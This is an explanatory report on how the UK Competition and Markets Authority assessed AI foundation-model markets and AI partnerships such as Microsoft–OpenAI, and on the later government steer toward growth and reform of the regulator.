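# The UK Competition and Markets Authority and AI: from concentration warnings to a growth remit

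## What did the CMA warn about in AI markets in 2023 and 2024?

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the United Kingdom's regulator for competition, mergers and consumer protection. In 2023 and 2024 it warned that a few large technology companies could come to control the market for foundation models, the large AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Much of what it said was conditional. In January 2025 the British government replaced the CMA's chair, and in May 2025 it told the regulator to put growth and investment first wherever it has discretion. These events raise the question of whether the CMA then changed its view of AI markets, its willingness to act on that view, or only its methods.

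### The regulator and the technology

The CMA is a non-ministerial department, so it is part of the government but no minister runs it or decides its cases. Ministers appoint its chair, who leads the board that sets its strategy. A chief executive runs the staff and the daily casework. In 2023 the chair was Marcus Bokkerink and the chief executive was Sarah Cardell. Independent panel members, rather than the chair or chief executive, decide the longest inquiries, which are in-depth merger cases and market investigations.

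The CMA can block a merger or clear it on conditions. It can fine companies that fix prices or abuse a dominant position. It can also investigate a whole market and order changes there even if nobody has broken the law. It acts against firms that mislead consumers, though in 2023 it still had to go to court to do so. A bill then before Parliament, now the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act), would let it set binding rules for the most powerful digital firms and directly fine firms that break consumer law up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

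A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data so that its developers or others can adapt it to many tasks. The expensive stage is pre-training, in which the model learns statistical relationships from hundreds or thousands of gigabytes of text or images. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller dataset to improve the model's behaviour or specialise it, for example in legal drafting. The difference in cost between the two stages matters to a competition regulator. Boston Consulting Group estimated in March 2023 that a new cutting-edge model cost $50 million to $90 million or more, while fine-tuning an existing one for a related task cost $10,000 to $100,000. If few firms can afford pre-training and thousands can afford fine-tuning, competition depends heavily on the terms on which those few firms give others access to their models.

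### From launch to first report

The CMA opened its review on 4 May 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. The review was partly a response to a March white paper in which the government asked regulators to think about how they would support AI. In the launch document, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), Cardell and Bokkerink gave a further reason. They recalled that after fast internet and smartphones arrived, a burst of new companies gave way to concentrated market power and unhappy consumers, and they wanted to look at AI before the same thing happened. They left AI alignment, jobs, copyright and privacy to other authorities. They also left out any detailed study of chips, but by April 2024 the CMA was promising a separate paper on them.

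The CMA published its full report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), on 18 September under the same title as the launch document. Staff spoke to over 70 developers, business users, consumer and industry bodies and academics, and drew on a Stanford University list of 160 models. Google accounted for 38 of the models, OpenAI for 18, and Google's sister laboratory DeepMind for 13. Anyone could freely use 68 of the 160. These counts are a poor measure of market power, since many of the models were research demonstrations that never earned anything. The CMA said it had found no systematic figures on usage, user numbers or revenue that would show who led the market. It had also not formally defined the market, which is normally the first step in a competition case.

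The CMA had mapped the AI supply chain, which starts with computing power (mostly Nvidia chips, which most developers rent through cloud providers), data, skilled engineers and money. Developers use these to make models, which they or other firms then build into search engines, office software and chatbots. Some companies work at every level. Google designs its own chips, trains its own models and puts them into its own products. Others cover every level through contracts, as Microsoft did with a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI that made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

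The CMA sketched a good and a bad future for this chain. In the good one, several independent firms compete to build leading models, newcomers can get the inputs they need, and business customers can switch easily between suppliers. In the bad one, only a handful of firms can build leading models, they keep those models closed and charge unfair prices, and consumers find themselves locked into one company's ecosystem. Which future arrives would depend on a set of open questions, and the CMA said which answers would worry it:

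- if proprietary data becomes necessary for training;
- if models have to keep growing to stay competitive;
- if customers insist on cutting-edge performance for most uses;
- if a few general models become good enough to serve nearly everyone;
- if scale and user feedback give large firms a lead that nobody can close;
- if open-source models run short of funding, meet licence restrictions or fall behind.

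To the CMA's credit, its warnings can be checked, but they are not forecasts. In a footnote, the CMA described its scenarios as stylised and said it took no view that they would happen. The law firm Cooley noted in *UK Antitrust Regulator Outlines Guiding Principles for AI Foundation Model Market* (2023) that the CMA's report did not identify any current competition concern.

In place of enforcement the CMA offered seven principles, which it listed in a press release, the CMA's *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*:

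- **Access:** developers can keep getting key inputs without unnecessary restrictions.
- **Diversity:** the market sustains a range of business models, open and closed.
- **Choice:** businesses have enough options in how they use models.
- **Flexibility:** they can switch models or use several at once.
- **Fair dealing:** no firm uses anti-competitive tying, bundling or favouring of its own products.
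- **Transparency:** users learn about the risks and limits of what a model produces.
- **Accountability:** developers and deployers answer for the outputs they give consumers.

None of them was binding.

### "Real concerns"

Seven months later, on 11 April 2024, Cardell said in a Washington speech, *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase*, that the CMA had been "curious" when it started and now had "real concerns". The CMA published a short update paper the same day and its longer *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) on 16 April.

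The principles barely changed. The CMA merged flexibility into choice because both concerned customers' ability to choose and switch models, which reduced the number of principles from seven to six. It also tied accountability more closely to transparency. Developers have to give the businesses that deploy their models enough accurate information for those businesses to inform their own users.

The position of a few companies drove the new tone. The CMA described an "interconnected web" of over 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. CMA staff worked from public sources, going back to 2019, and counted cash investments and any relationship that one of the firms itself called a partnership or collaboration. Microsoft's billions in OpenAI were therefore counted alongside agreements to list a start-up's model on a cloud marketplace. As far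 as the CMA could tell, most of the deals involved no stake of 50% or more. Staff left out Apple's own AI investments because they could not confirm that these were related to foundation models. The count is good evidence that the same six firms are involved throughout the market, but it reveals little about how much control any of them had.

The update also reported signs of competition. Developers had released over 120 models since September, bringing the known total above 330. Google and Anthropic both claimed to have beaten GPT-4, previously the clear leader, on a range of benchmarks. The CMA accepted that several firms were competing intensely but worried that this might not last. The largest firms held strong positions at both ends of the chain, which gave them the means to tilt the new market in their favour, and AI might disrupt their existing businesses, such as search, which gave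 them a motive. The CMA divided the danger into three linked risks.

### Control of inputs

A company that controls computing power, data or expertise could withhold them from rivals to keep them from building good models, or to protect an older business. A search company, for instance, has reason to fear a start-up whose model could power a better search engine, and it may also be renting computers to that start-up.

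The CMA had solid evidence that a few firms controlled key inputs to AI development, especially computing power. Developers told it that AI chips were scarce and that their cost might be limiting some developers' research. Only a handful of firms could rely on their own computing resources, and others had tied themselves to big cloud providers to secure supply. The CMA was less concerned about data, because it understood that no single source was essential. Its chapter on risks did not name any developer that a large firm had cut off from these inputs.

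The CMA's prediction, then, is that owners of scarce inputs will refuse to supply rivals, or will supply them on worse terms than their own model teams and partners. One documented case would be strong evidence for this. The CMA made a bolder claim about talent. It thought the companies with the most money might win the competition for staff, and that firms with neither a powerful partner nor their own supply chain might then struggle to survive. This claim can be tested by counting how many leading developers have neither some years later.

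The CMA favoured access as the remedy in principle, and for practical measures it pointed to a market investigation into cloud services that was already under way, its planned paper on chips, and the possible use of the coming digital markets powers on computing infrastructure. Cardell also warned that, although companies may compete for staff, the CMA would watch for talent deals whose outcome resembled the purchase of a whole company.

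### Control of routes to customers

Most people will use AI through products they already have, such as a phone, a search engine or a word processor, and the company behind each product decides which model it uses. The CMA warned that this company could pre-install its own model, bundle it with other software, or make rival models work less smoothly. It also described a feedback loop in which exclusive access to a leading model strengthens a product, the product gathers more user data, and the company uses that data to build better models.

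The CMA's examples were Microsoft, which had put its own and OpenAI's models into Office, Windows and Bing under the Copilot name, and Google, which was using its own model for AI answers in search. The claim that these integrations would shut out rivals was a prediction, and the CMA's first report contained a fair amount of evidence against it. The CMA noted that ChatGPT had become the fastest-growing app in history although OpenAI had little market presence beforehand. Business customers said they found it relatively easy to switch between models.

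The first report also explained when a firm gains from shutting out rivals. Suppose a company sells access to its model and competes with the customers who buy it. Cutting them off pays only if the extra profit from monopolising their market is larger than the licence fees it gives up. In 2023 firms were still working out how to charge for AI, so the CMA could not say whether the extra profit would exceed the lost fees.

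The prediction would hold only if people used the default model when they would otherwise have chosen another, and rival models lost ground as a result. A large market share for a pre-installed assistant would not be enough to confirm it, since the assistant might simply be good. The relevant principles were choice and fair dealing, and the CMA was to act through the DMCC Act. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *CMA publishes update on its initial review into AI foundation models*, read the CMA as suggesting that productivity software and mobile ecosystems would be priority areas for the new regime. The CMA insisted that it had not made even provisional decisions.

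### Partnerships that reinforce market power

Partnerships spread the other two dangers from one company to another. A start-up needs computing power and customers, so a large firm that has both can demand shares, exclusivity and a say in what the start-up builds. It might also take an early stake in a possible challenger to reduce a threat that may never materialise. The CMA also saw benefits, and said that such deals might be essential for independent developers to succeed.

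The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI was the main example, and the CMA was already examining whether it fell under merger law. Other partnerships took many forms. Google had a data deal with the online forum Reddit, and Amazon distributed models from the developer Cohere. Some investments combined cash with credits for the investor's computing services. Sometimes two of the six giants backed the same company, as Microsoft and Nvidia did with the start-up Inflection.

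The CMA's answer was to step up merger control. It listed features that would make it look harder at a deal:

- one party has power over a critical input;
- the models are highly capable, with significant potential;
- one party is already powerful in a market where the models could be used;
- one party gains influence over what the other develops or deploys, especially if they share information and their incentives line up.

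Cardell acknowledged that some of the arrangements were so complex and opaque that the CMA might need its merger powers just to find out what was in them. She also conceded that some deals might harm competition and still fall outside merger law, perhaps because the parties had designed them that way. The CMA was therefore making two separate predictions, and a review could support either one without the other. It predicted that at least some partnerships would legally count as mergers, and that some would weaken competition between the partners or shut out third parties.

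The CMA wrote much less about consumer protection. It worried about fake reviews, hidden advertising and false but confident-sounding answers from AI models, and it cited a case in which a passenger held an airline to account for its chatbot's bad advice. It said it would use its new fining powers if necessary.

### Was it too early?

Several people the CMA interviewed thought the danger of concentration was overstated. One market participant said that open-source developers competed effectively without the advantages of scale thought to protect the largest firms. In a leaked memo, a Google engineer similarly argued that open models were cheaper, easier to customise and less restricted. Two firms rejected the idea of a data feedback loop, saying that developers cannot feed user reactions directly into a model and mostly use them to spot broad problems. In the second round, some stakeholders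 told the CMA that the range of models was already good and likely to stay so despite some consolidation. Others feared that heavy-handed regulation would do damage, especially to open-source developers.

The CMA agreed with that last point, at least about AI rules in general, warning that burdensome regulation could leave only large firms able to comply. But it did not change its position on timing. Cardell said competition authorities "almost certainly" could or should have responded faster to the rise of the big digital platforms. She argued that technology markets can tip quickly towards one winner, and that authorities had learned this late.

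The history of digital platforms is a decent argument for regulators to pay attention to AI, because it shows that waiting can do harm, but it cannot establish whether foundation models are the same kind of market. Many platform markets tipped towards a few dominant firms because of network effects, where each new user made the service more valuable to the others. In 2023 the CMA wrote that it was not clear that the models then in use had any such effects. In 2024 it said that AI markets could tip if they turned out to have network effects, heavy personalisation or high returns to data, and that some AI products might have none of these. The CMA moved from curiosity to concern because of the large firms' positions in the AI supply chain, but it had not yet found that they had used those positions to harm anyone.

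In July 2024 the CMA, the European Commission, the US Department of Justice and the US Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement on competition in AI which, according to JD Supra's *The UK’s CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024), echoed the April findings. Agreement among the four authorities gave the warning more political weight, though they were all looking at the same few companies and announcements. The CMA's principles were not binding and its new digital markets powers would not start until January 2025, so merger control was the tool available to it for dealing with the partnerships in 2024.

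## What did the CMA's merger reviews of AI partnerships find?

The CMA reviewed five AI deals under merger law between December 2023 and March 2025. It decided that four fell outside its powers. It cleared the fifth, Microsoft's deal with the start-up Inflection, which was the only one whose effect on competition it assessed. None of the deals went to an in-depth inquiry.

### When a partnership counts as a merger

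Under the Enterprise Act 2002 the CMA can review a deal even if nobody buys a company. It first has to establish that the deal is a "relevant merger situation", and only then does it reach the question of competition. For a partnership the questions run as follows:

1. Has one firm gained enough control over the other? The lowest level that counts is material influence, the ability to affect the other firm's commercial policy. Next comes de facto control, the ability to decide that policy, and then legal control through a controlling interest. A firm that moves up a level can trigger a new review.
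2. Is the deal large enough? In 2024 the target firm needed UK turnover above £70 million, or the two firms together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK, with the deal increasing that share.
3. Is the CMA in time? For a completed deal it generally has four months from completion or from the date when the facts became known, whichever is later.
4. Could the deal substantially lessen competition? If the CMA sees a realistic prospect of that, it can open an in-depth inquiry.

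The tests for control and size give the CMA wide discretion. According to the law firm Willkie's *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026), a stake of 25% or more generally gives material influence, and a smaller stake can do so if the investor also has, say, a board seat. Contracts can also contribute to material influence. When the CMA calculates a share of supply, it chooses both the product and the measure, and neither has to match an economist's definition of a market.

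From 1 January 2025, the DMCC Act raised the turnover threshold to £100 million and limited the 25% share-of-supply test to deals in which at least one firm has UK turnover above £10 million. It also added a "hybrid" test for deals in which one firm already supplies at least 33% of a good or service in the UK and has UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has some connection to the UK. *Refining the UK competition regime*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains that the ordinary share-of-supply test requires the two firms to overlap. The hybrid test has no such requirement, so it suits deals in which a very large firm takes a stake in a small one that may one day challenge it.

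### Five decisions

| Deal | Decision | Main terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | 17 May 2024 | €15 million in convertible bonds; non-exclusive cloud and distribution deals | Not a merger: no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Microsoft hired almost the whole team and licensed the technology | A merger, cleared: no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition |
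| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | $4 billion, convertible into non-voting shares; non-exclusive cloud and distribution deals | Not a merger: too small in the UK |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Non-voting shares and convertible debt; non-exclusive cloud and distribution deals | Not a merger: no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Over $13 billion; exclusive licence; exclusive cloud supply, loosened in January 2025 | Not a merger: influence since 2019, but no step up to control |

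Mistral, a French developer, was the easiest case. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA calculated that Microsoft's bonds would convert into less than 1% of the company, with no board seat or special voting rights. Mistral had agreed to use Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and to sell its models there, but it bought most of its computing power elsewhere and also sold through other platforms. The decision is useful for assessing other deals because the CMA said that a contract for computing power could by itself give the supplier material influence if it locked the developer in or restricted how the developer sold its models.

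In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Amazon had the right to be consulted on significant business issues, and to be told first of any possible change of control so that it could make a counteroffer. But the CMA found that Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million and that the two firms did not together supply 25% of any product or service in the UK. The hybrid test might have got the CMA past these thresholds. Amazon was large enough for that test, but the CMA would also have had to find a UK product or service in which Amazon held a third of supply.

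Google's investment in Anthropic raised the question that the CMA had skipped for Amazon. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) does not give the amount, but *UK competition regulator drops probe into Google's Anthropic investment*, from the financial news site Sharecast, put the investment announced in October 2023 at up to $2 billion. Google's consultation rights were in a side letter the two firms first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of those rights only in April 2024, while it was reviewing Amazon's partnership, which supports Cardell's remark about how opaque these deals were.

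The CMA gave two main reasons for finding that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Other investors, whose interests might differ from Google's, had the same or similar rights, and Anthropic had arranged its supplies to avoid depending on one company. Both reasons are sensible under the test, but they are in some tension with the CMA's April 2024 warning about a web of partnerships around the same few firms, because the CMA treated the presence of another of those firms, Amazon, as evidence that Google's influence was limited.

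### Inflection: hiring a team as a merger

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, including its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and paid the company and its shareholders to waive any claims over the hiring. *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds*, an article on the technology site MSPoweruser, valued the deal at $650 million. Inflection continued to exist and kept its chatbot, Pi.

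Merger law applies to "enterprises", which the Act defines as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business. The Supreme Court has distinguished an enterprise from "bare assets", such as equipment bought and staff recruited on the open market. A firm acquires an enterprise if the things it takes over are worth more because another business was already using them together.

Microsoft argued that it had only recruited people. It said that each employee chose whether to move, that no offer depended on how many others accepted, and that the licence only protected the new staff from lawsuits for using what they knew. It also said that Inflection still owned its products and could do as it liked with them.

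The CMA disagreed, reasoning in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) that AI products go out of date quickly, so the team that develops them is the core of the business. Microsoft had gained a team that shared projects, priorities and ways of working, and could continue its consumer AI work immediately. The CMA said acquiring such a team could be enough for merger control to apply, even without the licence. This closes off an obvious way around the rules and follows through on Cardell's warning about talent deals.

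Inflection did not meet the turnover threshold, so the CMA measured size by UK web visits to 14 chatbots in February 2024. Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection together had 60–70% of these visits. ChatGPT alone accounted for 60–70%, while Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi had at most 5% each. The CMA therefore had jurisdiction only because it counted ChatGPT's share as Microsoft's, reasoning that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019.

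Pi's small share then counted against finding any harm. It ranked tenth of the 14, and its visits had barely grown, while visits to many rivals had increased. Inflection promoted Pi's emotional intelligence, but competitors did not regard this as a threat and could copy Pi's features. Potential business customers did not find Inflection's models more attractive than established alternatives. The CMA concluded there was no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition in either chatbots or foundation models.

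That seems right on the evidence, but the CMA tested only whether Microsoft had removed a competitor. It did not examine the other dangers it had described in April, such as a large firm withholding computing power or steering customers to its own model.

### OpenAI: influence without control

In its review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the CMA believed, and Microsoft accepted, that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019. The CMA's merger staff had not thought that deal worth investigating, because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in the UK. They looked again in February 2023, after Microsoft invested another $10 billion, and decided that its level of influence had not changed. By then the time limit for reviewing the original influence had run out, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto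 control.

Events in November 2023 suggested that it might have. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft announced that it had hired him. Microsoft also offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom threatened to leave. Within days Altman was back at OpenAI, which replaced most of its board. On 8 December the CMA invited comments on the partnership.

After reading the companies' internal documents, the CMA concluded in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events around Sam Altman's dismissal and return. OpenAI's board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the dismissal. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff had also put pressure on the board.

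The commercial evidence pointed to much more influence. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and for years its exclusive supplier of computing power. According to the CMA, Microsoft could use its control of that supply to put significant pressure on OpenAI. Microsoft's conduct, which the published decision leaves out, had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with some firms that used other clouds. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control, but in September 2024 it pointed to Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage.

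However, OpenAI had struck deals that did not suit Microsoft. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from Microsoft and several other investors, which made it less dependent on Microsoft's money. On 21 January 2025, Microsoft announced that it would give up part of its exclusivity. It kept a right of first refusal over new computing capacity and remained the only supplier for customers who use OpenAI's models through its API. But OpenAI could now build capacity with others, and the same day it announced the Stargate project, with an initial investment of $100 billion.

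The CMA acknowledged that there is no "bright line" between material influence and control. Material influence means being able to press or block a company, while control means being able to determine what it does. The CMA placed Microsoft at the high end of material influence, citing in particular the recent changes to computing supply. It therefore had no jurisdiction over the partnership "in its current form".

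The review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI took almost 15 months from the invitation to comment, while the Inflection and Alphabet reviews each took about four. The formal OpenAI inquiry lasted a day, with a launch on 4 March and a decision on 5 March, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). The statutory limit of 40 working days applies only once the CMA considers that it has enough information, so the months before the launch had no such deadline.

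The delay probably helped Microsoft, because in mid-2024 OpenAI had less outside money and still bought all its computing power through Microsoft. But if the CMA had decided then, it would not have had OpenAI's later account of Microsoft's leverage, so it is uncertain whether it would have found control.

### Did politics decide the OpenAI case?

The government replaced the CMA's chair on 21 January 2025, the day Microsoft announced its new terms with OpenAI. The CMA had already decided the other four cases. It decided the OpenAI case six weeks later, and the technology site TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported that critics suspected government pressure for growth may have guided the outcome.

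The timing of the decisions gives that suspicion limited support. The first four came before the change of chair, so it cannot explain them. The fifth has an explanation that also predates the change, because both companies had told the CMA in October 2024 about changes to their computing arrangements. The same official, Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, signed the Mistral, Alphabet and OpenAI decisions.

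But the dates don't show what decided a close case. The OpenAI case had no clear threshold, and the CMA removed much of the evidence from the published text, so outsiders cannot reassess it. Ministers' wishes may also have mattered before January. At most, the dates show that the CMA was already closing AI partnership cases on legal grounds under the old chair.

### Was merger law the wrong tool?

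The OpenAI decision provides the best argument that merger law missed the harm. The CMA had evidence that Microsoft used its position to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims, the kind of risk the CMA had warned about in 2024. But it could not assess whether competition had suffered, because merger law requires a change in control. A cloud supplier can gain power over a developer without such a change, gradually, as the developer needs more computing power.

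Timing adds to the problem, because OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK in 2019 and the partnership would have had difficulty meeting the size test for a review. Once OpenAI had become important, the CMA was too late to review the influence Microsoft had already gained.

In the CMA's defence, it applied the tests that Parliament set. *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*, in the trade publication ITPro, reported Bamford as saying that the decision concerned only jurisdiction and did not give the partnership a clean bill of health. The decision itself states that it is not a finding that the partnership raises no competition concerns. The CMA had also been willing to use its powers broadly, having treated a hiring spree as a merger six months earlier.

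The law worked well enough for Mistral, because Microsoft had little influence over the company. But it left the important question about OpenAI unanswered, and interpreting "control" more broadly would have been a poor substitute for a power to examine the contracts directly.

### Narrowing the tests

The government has since moved to make the CMA's jurisdiction more predictable, mostly by narrowing it. The CMA revised its own guidance on this in October 2025. On 20 January 2026, the Department for Business and Trade proposed going further by writing fixed lists of factors into the law for both material influence and share of supply (Osborne Clarke, 2026).

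According to the law firm Wiggin, the CMA would no longer be free to choose any criterion for share of supply and could use only value, cost, price, quantity, capacity and number of workers. The web visits that brought Inflection within its reach are not on that list, so the CMA would have to argue that they measure quantity. For material influence, the effect would depend largely on how the law treats contracts. A list limited to shares and board seats would omit the dependence on computing power that gave Microsoft much of its influence over OpenAI.

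Law firms had complained about both tests for years. Latham & Watkins' *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime* (2026) notes that the CMA had used them to intervene where companies might legitimately have expected it to lack jurisdiction. UK Private Capital, an investors' lobby group, called the lists an improvement but wanted the government to consider a test based on market share instead. The CMA told the government that "more sweeping or fundamental changes" were unnecessary and could create uncertainty.

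The consultation ran until 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Consults on Sweeping Reforms to the Mergers and Markets Regimes*. A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda* quotes the government's promise of a bill "as soon as Parliamentary time allows". The fixed lists cannot bind the CMA without that legislation.

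## Why was the chair replaced, and what does the growth steer require?

The government replaced the CMA's chair because it wanted a regulator that would do more for growth and investment. Ministers did not criticise the CMA's work on foundation models when they explained the change. But the instructions they issued four months later apply to all the CMA's work, including AI, and contain a passage on new technologies.

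### The pressure before January 2025

Businesses had complained for some time that the CMA intervened in too many deals. In 2023 it blocked Microsoft's takeover of the games company Activision Blizzard, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the UK "bad for business". The CMA later approved the deal. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, took up the complaint at an investment summit in October 2024, according to Alliance News' *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor* (2025). He promised that every regulator would take growth as seriously as the investors in the room did. His office said it would ask the CMA to prioritise growth, investment and innovation, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers oust CMA chair*.

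The CMA had already begun to adjust. In November 2024 Cardell promised a review of merger remedies, the conditions on which the CMA clears a deal that would otherwise harm competition. The CMA also set up a Growth and Investment Council so that businesses could raise their concerns with it directly.

In mid-January 2025 Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, and Jonathan Reynolds, then business secretary, called in the heads of the main regulators to explain how they would help growth. The CMA had set out its plans in a letter of 13 January. Ministers reportedly found its submission underwhelming. Yet on 22 January the government praised the CMA's "welcome commitments" on growth in a statement to Parliament, *The Competition and Markets Authority* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025). Since the CMA had made commitments, any disappointment was presumably about how far it was prepared to go.

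### A resignation, accepted

On 21 January the government announced that Marcus Bokkerink would step down and Doug Gurr would become interim chair. Bokkerink was less than halfway through a five-year contract. Gurr had run Amazon's UK business from 2016 to 2020 and was now director of the Natural History Museum and chair of the Alan Turing Institute, which does research on AI. According to the UK government's *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025), Reynolds had accepted Bokkerink's resignation. The government credited Bokkerink with achieving all five priorities he had set himself and said he would take up another public role.

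Reeves was franker in Davos hours later, saying that Bokkerink had decided to go but had also recognised it was time to "make way for somebody who does share the mission". Civil Service World reported that ministers had ousted him. It cited a government source who had told Sky News that the change signalled how serious ministers were about the culture of regulation.

These accounts can be reconciled, since a chair can formally resign because a minister wants him to. Reeves's explanation makes little sense unless Bokkerink knew that the government wanted someone else. Ministers therefore appear to have pushed him out, though their statements do not show how. On leaving, Bokkerink warned that the CMA should not become "vulnerable to short term expediency or vested interests".

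A new chair could change the CMA's priorities more easily than its decisions on in-depth cases, because an independent panel makes those decisions and the law bars the chair from taking part. Cardell, who had delivered the warnings about AI, stayed on as chief executive.

### What the steer asks for

A strategic steer is a non-binding statement of priorities that a government normally gives the CMA once per Parliament. Ministers published a draft for comment in February 2025 and the final text on 15 May. The UK government's *Strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* (2025) calls growth the government's "overriding national priority" and asks the CMA to help make the UK more attractive to international investors.

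The main instruction applies when the CMA chooses what to investigate or decides how to fix a problem. At those points it should give "appropriate consideration" to:

- prioritising interventions that favour growth and investment;
- focusing on markets and harms that particularly affect consumers and businesses in the UK;
- supporting the eight sectors that the government's industrial strategy relies on for growth.

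The CMA should also look at what authorities abroad are doing and avoid duplicating action that already deals with the problem in the UK. This could matter for AI, because the companies the CMA had warned about operate worldwide. A remedy imposed in the EU or the US might give the CMA a reason to hold back.

The steer applies only where the CMA has discretion. It does not change the legal tests for a merger or for the abuse of a dominant position, and ministers wrote that it should be read in line with the law. But the CMA chooses whether to study the market for foundation models and whether to ask about a partnership that the companies have not notified. It also chooses when to investigate whether a firm has strategic market status (SMS), the designation under the DMCC Act that lets the CMA set rules for a powerful digital firm. Most of what the CMA could do about AI begins with a choice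 like these, so the steer could have more influence over AI than its non-binding status suggests.

In a brief passage on new technologies, the government wrote that markets driven by emerging technologies are hard to predict, so the CMA should take "particular care" to put the benefits of growth and innovation first. One way to do so was to support the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's January 2025 programme for expanding computing capacity and the use of AI. In 2024, Cardell had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty and argued for acting early. Although the government did not tell the CMA to leave AI companies alone, it did ask the CMA to support a plan that needs a great deal of computing power. Some of the firms best placed to supply that power are ones the CMA had warned about.

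The final text is slightly more protective of the CMA than the UK government's *Draft strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* (2025). The words "independent" and "independently" appear once in the draft and four times in the final version, including in the sentence on how the CMA should use its digital markets powers. The government added "consumer benefit" to a heading that had mentioned only investment and growth. On emerging technologies, it now asked the CMA to collaborate with "all interested parties", which would include smaller rivals and customers as well as the largest firms. It left the three priorities almost unchanged.

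Whether the steer discourages enforcement depends on what one thinks produces growth. In May 2026 a group led by the browser developer Mozilla argued in an open letter that investors stay out of markets that incumbents have closed to competitors. The Balanced Economy Project's *BEP Joins 17 Signatories Urging UK Government and CMA to Deliver* sets out the group's complaint that the CMA was treating the steer as a reason to be lenient with dominant firms. Will Hayter, who leads the CMA's digital markets work, defended the steer in *On track* (2026), saying it was hard to argue that a competition authority should be anything other than swift, predictable, independent and proportionate.

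In the growth steer, the government asked the CMA to act swiftly against anti-competitive conduct, but also to resolve issues collaboratively and respond to feedback from business. Officials can cite the steer to support either a bold or a cautious approach, so the CMA's record since then is better evidence of what the steer requires in practice than its wording.

### How the CMA changed its work

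The CMA's main reform programme is called the 4Ps, for pace, predictability, proportionality and process. Macfarlanes credits the steer with encouraging it, but Cardell had started before ministers settled the final steer. In an early 2025 speech, *Promoting competition and protecting consumers in the digital age*, she was already extending the 4Ps from mergers to the new digital markets regime.

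For mergers, the programme mostly meant faster reviews. The CMA set itself a target of 25 working days for straightforward first-stage reviews, down from 35. It also became more open to remedies, and Gurr later described its position as clearing deals wherever it could, with conditions if necessary. Faster reviews do not harm competition if the CMA reaches the same decisions, but accepting remedies more readily is riskier because the merged company remains in place if a remedy fails.

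The CMA also cut its staff by about 10% because of a budgeting error from before Gurr's time, not because of the steer. It had underestimated how many posts would fall vacant and hired too many people, so it offered voluntary redundancy. It now has about 1,100 staff. In a survey taken around that time, only 27% of respondents wanted to stay for at least three more years.

The growth agenda then became part of the CMA's formal strategy for 2026 to 2029. Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope it is currently walking* (2026) lists the strategy's five aims. Two of them, promoting effective competition and championing consumers, are familiar. The other three are to foster a regulatory landscape that "attracts investment and instils business confidence", to help the government design policies that favour competition, and to prioritise UK interests.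 In early 2026 Cardell said that the CMA pursued "not competition for its own sake, but in service of national priorities".

That is a real change in how the CMA justifies its work, but the CMA kept enforcing the law. It said in a later speech, *The role of modern competition policy in an uncertain world*, that 2025 had been its second-highest year for competition fines. Gurr promised in his speech *Competition for growth* to block harmful deals that no remedy could fix. He gave that speech the day after the CMA designated Apple's and Google's mobile platforms under the new digital regime.

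### Who should decide the big cases?

In its January 2026 consultation, the government also proposed abolishing the independent panel. Committees of the CMA's board would instead decide in-depth merger cases and market reviews, as they already do in digital markets. At least half of each committee would be non-executive board members or outside experts from a government-appointed pool, according to Weil's *UK government sets out CMA reform agenda*.

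The government's argument, as Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime* explains, is that the CMA's leaders are accountable to Parliament for its performance but have no say in some of its most important decisions. Gurr called this a "broken link". He also said the two-stage system was slow and confusing to foreign businesses.

Critics see the panel as a safeguard. In a House of Lords debate on 14 May 2026, one peer warned that removing it could make decisions less independent (Parallel Parliament, *King's Speech Debate*, 2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss asked why the government needed such a radical change when the CMA's interventions had already fallen sharply.

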